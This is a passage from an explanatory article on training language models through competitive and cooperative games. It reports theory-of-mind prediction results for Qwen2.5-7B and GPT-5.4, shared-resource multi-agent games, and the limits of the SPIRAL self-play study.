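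After training to imitate good moves in recorded games, Qwen2.5-7B raised its average score as seeker from −13.5 to +2.3 against an opponent with second-order theory of mind. In a small separate test, however, its estimates of the probability of the opponent's next move were still less accurate than always answering 50%. Training reduced their average squared error from 0.168 to 0.131, but that constant answer would have given an error of only 0.052.

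Such skill can be narrow. As seeker, one model trained by reinforcement learning scored +38.3 against a program that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one, but only +1.0 against the opponent with second-order theory of mind and −8.6 against GPT-5.4. Xie and colleagues have no score from before this training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Training directly on the opponents' probabilities worked better. When Xie and colleagues told Qwen what kind of opponent it faced, its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. Without that information, the trained model did much worse, although including training examples that left it out reduced the error by about a third. The model improved by learning to predict recorded play and did not have to compete during training.

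Like o3 in the persuasion game, GPT-5.4 was much better at using information about another mind than at obtaining it. When Xie and colleagues told it what its opponent believed, it made the best available choice 96% of the time, up from 67%, though they tested only 54 decisions. Asking it to work out and write down those beliefs itself did not reliably improve its predictions.

### More players and shared resources

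Hu and colleagues suggest training varied models together because no single partner can present the full range of beliefs, preferences and strategies that a model will meet. They also expect cooperation and social norms to develop only when each model deals with many others.

Games over a shared resource would be closer to the original argument for competition. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes such a game, similar to the apple-gathering experiment. If everyone takes as much as possible in a single round, the resource is gone for good. But the study is about how groups of language models behave, which does not show what a model would learn from training on the game.

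*SPIRAL* is a limited test of what models can learn from competition. Its largest models had 8 billion parameters, every game had two players, and the gains began to level off with longer training. One of the games, tic-tac-toe, is so simple that a model soon learns nothing new from it, even against an opponent that keeps learning.
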